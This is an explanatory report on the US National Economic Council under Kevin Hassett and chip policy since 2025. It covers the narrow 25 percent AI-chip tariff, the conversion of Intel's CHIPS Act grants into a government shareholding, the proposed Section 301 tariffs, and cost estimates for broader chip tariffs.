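# Kevin Hassett's National Economic Council and US chip policy since 2025: tariffs, the Intel stake and export deals

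## Who is Kevin Hassett, and how much power does the National Economic Council have over chip policy?

Kevin Hassett is an American economist who has directed the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates economic policy advice to the president, since January 2025. Since then, the Trump administration has put a tariff on some imported chips, turned subsidies for Intel into a shareholding in the company, and asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of what they earn from selling AI chips to China. Hassett has defended these measures in public, but he had no legal authority to order any of them. That authority lies with the president and several departments, chiefly the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick.

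### Why chips matter to AI, and why Taiwan makes the best ones

Training an AI model means repeating the same simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, an enormous number of times. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions at once. AI chips, many of which descend from graphics processors for video games, carry out thousands of these operations in parallel. Developers of leading models link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers. Running a finished model takes the same kind of hardware. A company that cannot get enough chips has to train smaller models or serve fewer customers, and a country faces much the same limits.

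Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and AMD sells a competing line. Neither owns a factory to make them, so both rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987 with nearly half its starting capital from Taiwan's government. TSMC makes only chips that other companies design, so it does not compete with its customers and could collect orders from almost all of them. That volume paid for factories that now cost $20 billion or more each, and it gave TSMC's engineers long practice at reducing defects, which is much of the difficulty at the smallest scales. Intel, which built its factories mainly for its own designs, fell behind in the late 2010s. Common estimates put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent, though TSMC now also makes some of them in Arizona.

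The security argument for drawing chip factories to the United States is that China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or war could cut off the supply of chips from the island. Export controls are meant to address a separate worry, that Chinese companies and the Chinese military could use American-designed chips to build advanced AI.

### Tariffs, grants and licenses

A tariff is a tax on imports. Under a 25 percent tariff, a US company that imports a $10,000 processor from Taiwan owes the government $2,500. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, but Congress has passed laws handing parts of that power to the president. The most important of these for chips is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department must first investigate, through its Bureau of Industry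 and Security (BIS), and report within 270 days. If the report finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and how to respond. He can choose a tariff, a quota or negotiations. He does not have to follow the department's recommendation, and Congress does not vote.

The president makes the final decision, but the Commerce Department does much of the drafting. In September 2026, Lutnick described the chip tariff policy then in preparation as "targeted". He said that companies producing in the United States would not pay, while those that do not build there should expect duties, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

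The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law, makes American chip factories cheaper to build. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. The department chooses among applicants, negotiates a contract with each winner and pays the company as it reaches agreed milestones. In November 2024, for instance, it awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion toward its factories in Arizona. The law also created a tax credit for chip plants, and the Treasury writes the rules for it. Officials have much less discretion over the credit than over grants, because any company that meets the conditions can claim it without negotiating.

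The NEC has no vote at any stage of export licensing. An export license is government permission to sell a controlled product abroad. BIS decides which products need a license for which destinations, then approves each application, refuses it or attaches conditions. Nvidia, for example, needs a license to ship one of its advanced AI chips to a buyer in China. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review applications and object. Disputes go through a series of committees and can reach a cabinet-level board and finally the president.

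### What the NEC can and cannot do

President Bill Clinton created the NEC on January 25, 1993, by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. The council therefore has no powers from Congress, and its director takes office without a Senate vote. In *Remarks on the Establishment of the National Economic Council*, Clinton (1993) said he wanted to widen a group that had traditionally consisted of the Treasury, the budget office and the Council of Economic Advisers. Commerce, Labor, Energy, the trade office and others would join "so that we can all work together."

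The text of the order, the White House's *Establishment of the National Economic Council* (1993), lists eighteen members, with the president in the chair. It sets out four functions:

- coordinating the making of economic policy, domestic and international
- coordinating economic advice to the president
- checking that decisions and programs fit the president's goals
- monitoring how departments carry out the president's economic agenda

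The order refers to the official now called the NEC director as the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. He heads the staff, which today numbers about 25, and calls meetings when the president tells him to. He presides only if both the president and the vice president are away. The order does not allow him to set a tariff, sign a grant or issue a license.

Under the order's strongest-sounding clause, all departments "shall coordinate economic policy through the Council." That gives a director grounds to ask to join almost any discussion of chips. But the order sets no penalty for bypassing the NEC, and a president can choose to deal directly with a cabinet secretary. For example, Gary Cohn, the first NEC director of Trump's first term, opposed Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum, but in March 2018 Trump sided with Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, who favored them. Cohn announced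 his resignation within days.

The White House's *Organization of the National Economic Council*, a presidential directive from March 1993, makes the council the "principal forum" for economic questions that need a decision by the president. By that test, a Section 232 tariff belongs before the council, since only the president can impose one. A CHIPS Act grant or an export license ordinarily doesn't need to go there, because the Commerce Department can complete either by itself. The test was harder to apply in 2025, when Trump personally negotiated with the chief executives of Intel and Nvidia over matters that would normally have stayed inside the department.

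Two other offices hold powers that the NEC lacks. The US Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements, which can include promises about chip tariffs, and can impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices under a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Treasury, apart from its work on the tax credit, leads the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. The 1993 order also keeps the Treasury secretary as the government's senior economic official and the president's "chief economic spokesperson." Although Hassett speaks on television, the order gives the NEC director a job behind the scenes.

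Congress has treated the Commerce Department as the decision-maker on chip exports. In late 2026 the Senate Banking Committee asked Lutnick to testify about the handling of Nvidia's exports. He agreed to appear on December 10 but backed out, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he was prepared to compel him, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. Scott also told Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer to preserve their documents. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) then announced that Lutnick would testify voluntarily on December 17. The choice of witness is only partial evidence of who made the decisions, since White House advisers rarely testify before Congress under any administration, but it is consistent with the statutes on who is responsible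 for a license.

### The NEC's documented part in chip decisions

The NEC has at times had a formal role in chip policy. In August 2022 President Biden set up a steering council to guide CHIPS Act spending and made the NEC director one of its three co-chairs. The Commerce Department still chose the recipients and signed the awards. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to plan a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds investments on behalf of the public, and to coordinate closely with his economic policy assistant, Hassett. Hassett later used the idea of such a fund to explain the government's stake in Intel, though the order itself did not concern chips.

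The evidence of Hassett's role is thinner for the measures at the center of the chip policy. The public record shows him explaining on television the decisions about the Intel stake and the payments from China sales, but not negotiating the terms or settling a disagreement between departments. He may have done both out of public view, because the NEC works through meetings and memos that usually stay confidential for years. His television appearances show what the White House wanted the public to hear, but they are weak evidence of who made the decisions.

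Two recent examples show Hassett in this role. On November 29, 2026, he defended the administration on two Sunday programs over Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had just reinstated as chief executive after an affair that raised security questions. Hassett played down the risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Top Trump economic adviser downplays security risk of Huang affair* (2026). Five days later, reporters asked him about the MATCH Act, proposed legislation that the Dutch fear would cost ASML, their country's maker of chip manufacturing machines, much of its revenue. Hassett replied that he needed more information before he could answer, according to the transcript in Christopher (2026), *Kevin Hassett Riffs On Disastrous Jobs Report 12-04-2026*.

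He was much readier to talk about Nvidia in the same exchange. He said the company's current chip was ten times better than the one under discussion in the Senate hearings, and that another chip, ten times better again, would follow, perhaps within twelve months. He concluded that the United States would stay a hundred times ahead of the best chip China could get. He did not say whether "better" meant speed, cost or energy use. The gap also depends on which chips BIS and the president let Nvidia sell to China.

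### Hassett's career and earlier views

Hassett was born in Massachusetts in 1962, earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Pennsylvania and spent much of his career at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. His academic specialty is taxation, particularly how taxes on companies affect investment and wages. In a 1994 paper with Jason Cummins and Glenn Hubbard, he used past tax reforms as natural experiments and found that companies' spending on equipment responded more strongly to tax changes than many economists had believed. That finding lends some support to a tax credit for chip plants, which lowers the cost of investing for every company that qualifies, but it has little bearing on a deal in which the government negotiates for shares in one company.

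Hassett chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's group of research economists, from September 2017 to June 2019. He returned for a few months in 2020 as a senior adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 Trump considered him to succeed Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The job went to Kevin Warsh (The Straits Times, *Kevin Hassett expected to leave Trump administration, report says*, 2026), and Hassett stayed at the NEC.

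In 2018, while Hassett was its chairman, the Council of Economic Advisers published *The Opportunity Costs of Socialism*, a 72-page report on state control of the economy. Of his earlier work, it is the closest point of comparison for his recent statements. The report responded to growing support for self-described socialists in Congress and among voters, though Hassett called it "an academic one" and not "a political document" in an interview for Fox Business' *Trump administration denounces socialism and its cost in new report*. Its central claim is that high tax rates, state monopolies and centralized control weaken people's reasons to work and innovate, so a country produces less, and worse, than it could. Its evidence, as excerpted in the Acton Institute's *Study*, includes estimates of farm output before and after nationalization, similar estimates for a socialist takeover of an oil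 industry, and comparisons across countries between economic freedom and output per worker.

Critics of the Intel stake can fairly quote this report, though it does not condemn the stake outright. Its examples are of governments that took over whole industries, while Intel still has private shareholders and strong competitors. A minority stake leaves most market pressures in place. The argument about incentives still applies in a weaker form, because a government that owns part of a chipmaker gains when that company does well and also writes the tariffs and export rules for the company's rivals. An economist who held the report's 2018 views would at least want to know what keeps the government's ownership from influencing those rules.

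It is uncertain how much longer Hassett will remain director. On November 13, 2026, Semafor cited three people familiar with the plans in reporting that he was likely to leave in the coming weeks and had been asking about outside jobs since before the November 3 midterm elections. Semafor added that the plans could change, according to The Straits Times. Hassett told CNBC the same day that the report was "not true," and a White House official said it had no factual basis, according to Xinhua's *U.S. National Economic Council director denies report he's leaving White House* (2026). Officials often deny such reports until they leave, so the denial is weak evidence that he will stay.

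Semafor named two possible successors, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his counselor, David Zervos. Bessent could hold both posts, which would put the official who brokers between departments in charge of one of them. There had been no announcement by December 4, and Hassett was still speaking for the administration on jobs and chips.

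## What did the semiconductor tariff investigation lead to?

The investigation led to a 25 percent tariff on a very small group of AI chips, in force since January 15, 2026. It also led to a plan for a much broader tariff, which Trump had apparently not ordered by early December. Companies still don't pay the new tariff on nearly all the chips they import for use in the United States.

### From the opening to the report

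BIS opened the Section 232 investigation on April 1, 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's analysis, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The investigation covered chips, the machines that make them, and "derivative products", a category that can include almost anything with a chip inside.

In April 2025, the administration spared smartphones, computers and some other electronics from its "reciprocal" tariffs, the country-by-country duties that Trump had announced on April 2. Soon after, on Sunday, April 13, Trump wrote that the government would look at "the WHOLE ELECTRONICS SUPPLY CHAIN", and Hassett told CNN that a chip investigation was starting under Section 232, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Trump mulls semiconductor levies after lifting reciprocal tariffs on electronics* (2025) recounts. Hassett gave a military reason, calling chips an "important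 part of a lot of defense equipment" in remarks that The Washington Times (2025) quoted. The same day, Trump promised to announce a chip tariff rate within a week, with flexibility for some companies, according to Mason, Chiacu and Layne, in *Tariffs on imported semiconductor chips coming soon, Trump says*, but the first chip tariff came nine months later.

Hassett explained the law at more length to reporters outside the White House on April 14, a date taken from the reporters' questions in Rev's transcript, *Kevin Hasset Speaks to Press*. He said that a country that buys its cannonballs from an adversary might run out of them in a war, so it can put a tariff on cannonballs. Asked whether iPhones would get an exception, he answered that the issue was "not a question of exemption or not, but covered or not", and left the details to technical and legal experts. He also predicted that "pretty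 much everything's going to be covered" by one tariff law or another.

The cannonball analogy fits chips only in part. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced processors and memory, are American partners, and the danger is that China could cut off their shipments. A tariff reduces that danger only if it causes companies to build plants somewhere safer. Until those plants open, the military pays more for the same chips. Bucci (2026) raised this objection in *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs*. He praised Trump's trade policy in general but warned that broad chip tariffs could raise defense costs, create supply bottlenecks and help China.

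Trump announced a much higher rate while the investigation was still open. On August 6, 2025, he said the government would put a tariff of "approximately 100%" on chips, with "no charge" for companies building in the United States, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was beside him, and Apple was adding $100 billion to its planned American investment. The exemption also covered companies that had only committed to build, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to levy 100% tariff on imported chips* (2025), but Trump said he would bill them later if they did not build.

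Taiwan's government announced the next day that TSMC was exempt because of its American factories, according to AFP's *TSMC gets a reprieve from Trump's 100% chip tariffs* (2025). Smaller companies had no factories that could earn them an exemption. Adafruit, a New York electronics maker, buys chips from distributors and from suppliers in the Philippines and Taiwan. Its founder, Limor Fried, told PBS (2025) that the company was still waiting for official guidance and that its costs would rise if its chips were not exempt. No order followed, and importers never paid the 100 percent tariff.

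The Commerce Department delivered its report on December 22, 2025, five days before the investigation's 270-day limit. It did not publish the report, so outsiders know the findings mainly from the summary in Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). According to that summary, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures only approximately 10 percent of the chips it requires". Because of the word "fully", the 10 percent presumably excludes an AI chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC fabricates in Taiwan, although much of the profit goes to Nvidia. The proclamation does not explain how the department counted chips that cross borders between stages of production.

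### What Proclamation 11002 taxes

Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, 2026, adopting a two-phase plan. In the first phase, the administration negotiates with other governments and taxes "a very narrow category" of chips at 25 percent. In the second, after the negotiations, it may impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with an offset program that lowers the duty for companies investing in American production.

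The annex, in the Federal Register (2026), defines the narrow category by two measurements. The first is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. The second measurement is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can exchange with its memory each second. The tariff applies only if both measurements fall inside one of two bands:

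- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The same calculation for other chips, using their makers' published specifications, shows how narrowly the tariff is targeted.

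| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Bandwidth (GB/s, approx.) | Inside a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, its memory is too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, it is above both |

The White House named the H200 and the MI325X in its fact sheet, Supply Chain Dive reported. The tariff does not cover the B200, a newer and much faster chip, because the bands have upper limits. That would be a strange design for a tariff meant mainly to bring chipmaking home. White & Case infers that the real target is H200 and MI325X chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and that the tariff lets the government collect money on those sales.

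A server that contains a covered chip can owe the duty too, because the annex includes articles with such chips inside. But even a covered product pays nothing if the importer can claim one of seven uses in the United States:

- data centers, defined as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups, a category borrowed from securities law that can include companies with revenue of up to about $1.2 billion a year
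- consumer products outside data centers, such as gaming computers and cars
- civilian industry outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The commerce secretary can add further exemptions. The 100-megawatt threshold favors the largest operators, because a company adding 20 megawatts would have to qualify under another heading. White & Case notes that the instructions do not specify how importers should prove the intended use.

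### The $143 billion that entered largely untaxed

Importers paid little or no tariff on about $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 percent duty would have come to $35.8 billion if companies had imported just as much at the higher price, but some would have bought less, delayed projects or built data centers abroad.

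The calculation also assumes that every unit contained a taxable chip. Hsiao attributes the missing revenue to the data-center exemption, but the technical bands probably explain part of it, since many AI servers now use chips faster than the H200. To tax all $143.2 billion, Trump would have to widen the bands and end the exemption, both of which he could do in the second phase.

In the proclamation, Trump told the commerce secretary to update him on the market for data-center chips by July 1, 2026, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the department had not published the update by August 27, which left data-center operators planning around an exemption that might not last. But the proclamation does not require publication, so Trump may have received the update on time.

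### The planned second phase and the 300 percent threat

The day after Trump signed the 25 percent duty, a White House official described it as a "phase one" action (Lawder, 2026, *White House says 25% semiconductor tariffs a 'phase one' action*). The proclamation set no date for phase two but noted that the president may take other measures if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended on July 13.

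In late August, Politico reported that Commerce officials were pushing for the broader tariff. According to a summary of the report by TrendForce, a market research firm, one proposal would let a company import chips duty-free up to a limit based on how much production it pledged to bring to the United States, and the administration was considering a phase-in period. Other ideas were to set separate rates and quotas for individual countries, and to tax products made with chips, such as laptops, game consoles and servers. When CNBC asked Lutnick on September 2 whether he favored tying relief to investment, he replied, "Yeah. It's exactly right," The Korea Times reported. He cited as a model the administration's drug tariffs, under which drugmakers that built in America had received relief.

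The January trade deal with Taiwan already contains a version of this. A Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the US may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. For a plant designed to make 100,000 wafers a year, the allowance would be 250,000. Such a system helps companies that can afford to build a chip factory much more than those that only buy chips.

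On December 4, 2026, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's site in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reported the threat as new pressure on South Korea's two big memory makers, although Trump did not limit it to chips. A 300 percent tariff would add $30,000 to the cost of a $10,000 processor, enough to end most trade in it. It would also conflict with the administration's trade deals with South Korea, Japan, the European Union and Switzerland, which cap the chip tariff at 15 percent, according to *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*, an analysis by the center-right think tank American Action Forum.

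Trump does not seem to have ordered the second phase yet. Lee's account, published on December 6, describes Trump's threat and a separate proposal under another trade law, but no new chip tariff.

### Section 301 and the Supreme Court

The US Trade Representative (USTR) made the separate proposal under Section 301, the law on unfair foreign practices. On November 25, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer determined that 14 economies had harmed American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity, according to USTR (2026). The highest proposed rate is 35 percent, for Vietnam. None of the proposed rates is in effect, and written comments are due by January 5, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Newsroom America gives South Korea's rate as 15 percent, while Lee gives it as up to 25 percent before exemptions and existing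 trade commitments.

USTR criticized South Korea's memory industry as too concentrated, but the duties it proposed would not apply to chips. 안 (2026) explained in South Korea's *Electronic Times* (*반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*) that the notice excludes goods that fall under Section 232, including chips, steel and cars, because they have their own tariffs. The exclusion prevents the government from charging twice for the same product, but for now it would also leave ordinary Korean memory chips free of both duties, since the Section 232 tariff doesn't apply to them.

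The chip tariff also survived the administration's largest court defeat. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs, does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect Sections 232 and 301. Hassett relied on that distinction on CNN on November 29, when Jake Tapper asked why the White House kept finding new grounds for tariffs instead of asking Congress. "Well, it's not the same thing whatsoever," he replied, according to IANS's *White House economic adviser defends Trump's remaining tariff powers* (2026). He added that the remaining laws require longer procedures, including public comment.

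Hassett was right about the law, because Congress delegated these powers in separate statutes, each with its own conditions. But the ruling undid much of his 2025 prediction that nearly everything would be covered. The reciprocal tariffs, which he had described as covering most goods outside Section 232, are gone, and the Section 232 tariff on chips is very narrow.

### Who would pay for a broader tariff?

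Hassett has argued that foreign producers bear much of the cost of tariffs. On ABC on April 6, 2025, speaking of tariffs in general, he said he did not expect a big effect on American consumers, because foreign suppliers had "very inelastic supply". Such a supplier has few other customers and keeps producing even at a lower price, so it cuts its price to offset the tariff. He did not apply this argument to chips in his April 14 remarks. When a reporter asked how small businesses could survive a 145 percent tariff on Chinese goods, he said officials were taking their calls and helping them find other suppliers.

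The argument is weak for advanced chips. TSMC has little reason to cut its prices while customers around the world compete for its output, and American buyers can't easily switch to another maker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, therefore assumes that buyers would pay almost the entire tariff. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) puts computing equipment at 78 percent of data-center spending and imports at about 80 percent of that equipment. A 25 percent tariff would then add 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 15.6 percent, to the price of a data center.

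CCIA then estimates how much planned construction the higher price would cancel, delay past 2030 or drive abroad. It assumes 10 percent for projects that the big cloud companies fund themselves, 40 percent for projects by developers that rely on debt, and 20 percent for the rest. Weighted by size, these shares average about a fifth of planned construction, or $450 billion over five years. CCIA estimates that this would reduce economic output by $90 billion a year and put 243,000 jobs at risk.

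The 15.6 percent is reasonable arithmetic if the tariff covers servers as well as chips. The $90 billion is much less certain, because CCIA chose the cancellation rates by judgment, and halving them would halve the result. The estimate also counts a data center that moves to Canada as a full loss, although Nvidia would still sell the chips for it. Another reason for caution is that CCIA's members would pay the tariff. Even so, the calculation shows how much the tariff's design matters. A 10 percent rate would cut the estimated loss to $45 billion a year, and keeping the 25 percent rate but exempting servers would cut it to about $36 billion.

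The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all chips would lower output per person across the economy by $170 in the first year and by nearly $5,000 by the tenth. The loss grows because chips go into the equipment that makes other industries more productive, so a country that buys fewer of them falls further behind each year. Ten-year forecasts are uncertain, especially when AI is changing how much computing power companies want. They also depend on whether new American plants eventually bring prices down.

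The tariff now in force costs far less than the tariffs assumed in either estimate. American Action Forum put the annual cost of a 25 percent tariff at $31 billion if it applied to all of the roughly $240 billion in chip imports, $10 billion after the caps in trade deals, and $4 billion to $8 billion after exemptions based on how the chips are used. Those figures assume the tariff covers chips in general, but the annex covers only two narrow bands, so the true cost is probably below $4 billion.

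### Have the tariffs brought factories?

Hassett cited cars as his example of production that was returning quickly. On April 14, 2025, he said that car plants had been running at about 60 percent of capacity and were adding shifts. Chip production can't return that way because the United States has few idle advanced chip plants, and new ones take years to build.

The best evidence in the administration's favor is TSMC's planned American investment. In July 2026 the company raised it by $100 billion to $265 billion, an increase that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited to the January deal with Taiwan. On December 4 TSMC added another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). TSMC can slow these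 plans if demand falls.

The tariff probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020, raised its planned investment to $65 billion by 2024 with the help of a CHIPS Act grant, and raised it again to $165 billion in March 2025, a few weeks before the investigation opened. Trump was already threatening chip tariffs by then, which may have influenced the last increase. Demand for AI chips has also grown enormously, which would have justified new factories somewhere. The 25 percent duty itself can hardly have mattered, because it applies to so few chips. Any effect came from the threat of a broader tariff and the relief that the Taiwan deal offered.

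Cost is the main obstacle to going further. CCIA estimates that TSMC's production costs are 50 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan, while Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips made there would cost between 5 and 20 percent more. A 25 percent tariff could make Arizona the cheaper source for American buyers if Su is right, but many of them would keep importing and pay the tariff if CCIA is.

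Solidigm, a subsidiary of South Korea's SK hynix, has canceled two plants in Marcy, New York, that were to cost about $45 billion and make NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Lee attributes the cancellation to export controls. SK hynix wanted to ship more American-made equipment to its factory in Dalian, China, and use revenue from flash memory sales to help pay for the New York plants, but Washington has not granted the export licenses. The threat of tariffs was not enough to save the project.

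SK hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana, which it announced in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The plant will package high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and will not replace the flash production planned for New York. The company broke ground in August 2026 and expects mass production in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends.

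## How did CHIPS Act grants become a government stake in Intel?

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and Intel promised the government up to 433.3 million new shares in return. Hassett defended the deal on television as a first step toward a sovereign wealth fund. An Intel shareholder has sued to cancel the deal, and a federal judge in Delaware will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

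### Trump's attacks on the CHIPS Act

In a speech to Congress on March 4, 2025, Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and told lawmakers to get rid of it, according to the shareholder's lawsuit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). He said the government was giving away "hundreds of billions of dollars", but Congress had provided about $52 billion for grants, loans and research, plus the tax credit.

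Congress kept the CHIPS Act and, in the tax bill that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, raised its tax credit from 25 to 35 percent of what a company invests in a chip plant. A $10 billion investment now earns a credit of $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

The grants were easier for the administration to change because the Commerce Department manages each contract. On March 31, 2025, Trump created the United States Investment Accelerator inside the department and told it to negotiate "much better deals" than Biden's officials had. The department paused Intel's remaining grants that month, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

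Intel had the most to lose because it had won the most CHIPS Act money. It had a November 2024 contract worth up to about $7.9 billion and a separate award of about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. It lost about $19 billion in 2024. In December 2024, its finance chief, David Zinsner, called the main contract "ironclad". By late June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion under that contract and was waiting for another $850 million it had claimed, according to Paisner.

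### From a demand to resign to a deal

On August 6, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, released a letter to Intel's chairman about the company's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Cotton wrote that Tan reportedly held stakes in hundreds of Chinese technology companies, eight of them with ties to the Chinese military. The next morning Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately", Fortune (2025) reported.

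Tan asked the chief executives of Microsoft and Nvidia for help and then spent about forty minutes with Trump in the Oval Office on August 11, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025). Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended. Semafor's *Intel’s Lip-Bu Tan soothes Trump in Oval Office* (2025) reported that Trump afterward called Tan's rise "an amazing story". Trump later said he had suggested at the meeting that Intel give the United States 10 percent of the company, and that Tan had agreed to consider it. In another account, Trump said Tan came in "wanting to keep his job and he ended up giving us $10 billion".

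About a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, made Intel an offer by phone. What he said became public in November 2026, when WIRED published newly unsealed documents from the lawsuit, summarized in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). In a follow-up call, according to Intel's notes, Shapiro told Zinsner not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary for Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but warned of "consequences" he could not predict. He also urged them to consider how the administration's support might help Intel with customers.

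Intel's board met on August 14, 20 and 22. On August 20 it found that the proposed terms "were not, in their current form, attractive to the company", according to its minutes. It approved the deal on August 22, and Intel announced the agreement that day, fifteen days after Trump had told its chief executive to resign.

### What Intel and the government agreed

Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at an average of $20.47, using $5.7 billion from the main grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. The stock closed that day at $24.80, so the government got a discount of about 17 percent. The announced stake of 9.9 percent is based on the number of shares that existed before the deal. The stake is about 9.0 percent when the new shares are included in the total.

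The government did not receive all the shares at once. In Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to investors on the signed agreement, the company described two batches:

- 274.6 million shares in exchange for the $5.7 billion, which the government paid in full on August 27
- 158.7 million shares in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them until the government pays the Secure Enclave money

The government gets one share from escrow for each $20 of Secure Enclave money that Intel receives. If some of the money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying for them, and Intel cancels the rest.

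The government also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each until August 2030. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which runs Intel's factories and makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. At the November 27, 2026 share price of $57.40, using the warrant would bring the government a profit of about $9 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore discourages Intel from selling control of its factories, which is probably its purpose.

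Besides cash, Intel got looser terms on its grants. The original contract tied payments to construction milestones and required Intel to share part of a project's cash flow with the government if it exceeded certain thresholds. The department dropped both conditions, along with most workforce requirements, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the August 27 closing. It kept the limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and the ban on using the grants for dividends or share buybacks.

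### Hassett's defense

On August 25, Hassett said on CNBC that Trump and Lutnick had struck the deal to make it easier for Intel to get its CHIPS Act money, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kevin Hassett Says US Government’s Equity Stake In Intel Is Like A Down Payment On A Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Reuters' *White House's Hassett says U.S. could take stakes in other industries* reports that he also said the money was going out as planned. But the Commerce Department had held up the money for months, then paid it on new terms.

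Hassett also complained that the government had been "giving money away" to companies, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump advisor says US may take stakes in other firms after Intel* (2025) reported. Grants do usually leave taxpayers with no share of a company's success, but Intel's grant gave the government a claim to part of the cash flow if the new plants did very well. The August deal replaced that claim with shares in the whole company, which are much easier to value and sell.

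Hassett argued more broadly that the stake was a "down payment on a sovereign wealth fund" (quoted in Colvin, 2025, *Trump’s Intel deal gambles with the perils of picking national champions*). In December 2025 he compared such stakes to Norway's fund (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds*). Like Norway, the United States would own shares whose gains belong to the public.

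The comparison fails because the two governments choose and manage investments differently. Norway's fund invests the country's oil and gas income in thousands of companies, all abroad, so the government has little reason to favor any of them. The Trump administration picked one American chipmaker and paid with grant money while running a large budget deficit. Norway's central bank manages the fund under rules the government sets in advance. Hassett has said that Trump himself will decide how long to hold the Intel stock, according to Newsquawk's *US White House NEC Director Hassett says Trump will make the call*.

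When Hassett was asked on CNBC whether the government might take stakes in companies such as AMD or TSMC, he called Intel "a very, very special circumstance" because it was due so much CHIPS Act money. He then said he was sure there would be more transactions, in the chip industry or others, according to StratNews Global's *White House Hints at More Equity Stakes After Intel Deal*.

### Are the shares really non-voting?

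The government's Intel shares are common stock with voting rights. The Commerce Department has promised to vote them as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions. Hassett, however, said on CNBC that the government would hold "shares that don't have voting rights" and would stay out of how companies are run. AP's *Trump turns $11.1B in US government funds into a 10% stake* also described the stock as non-voting.

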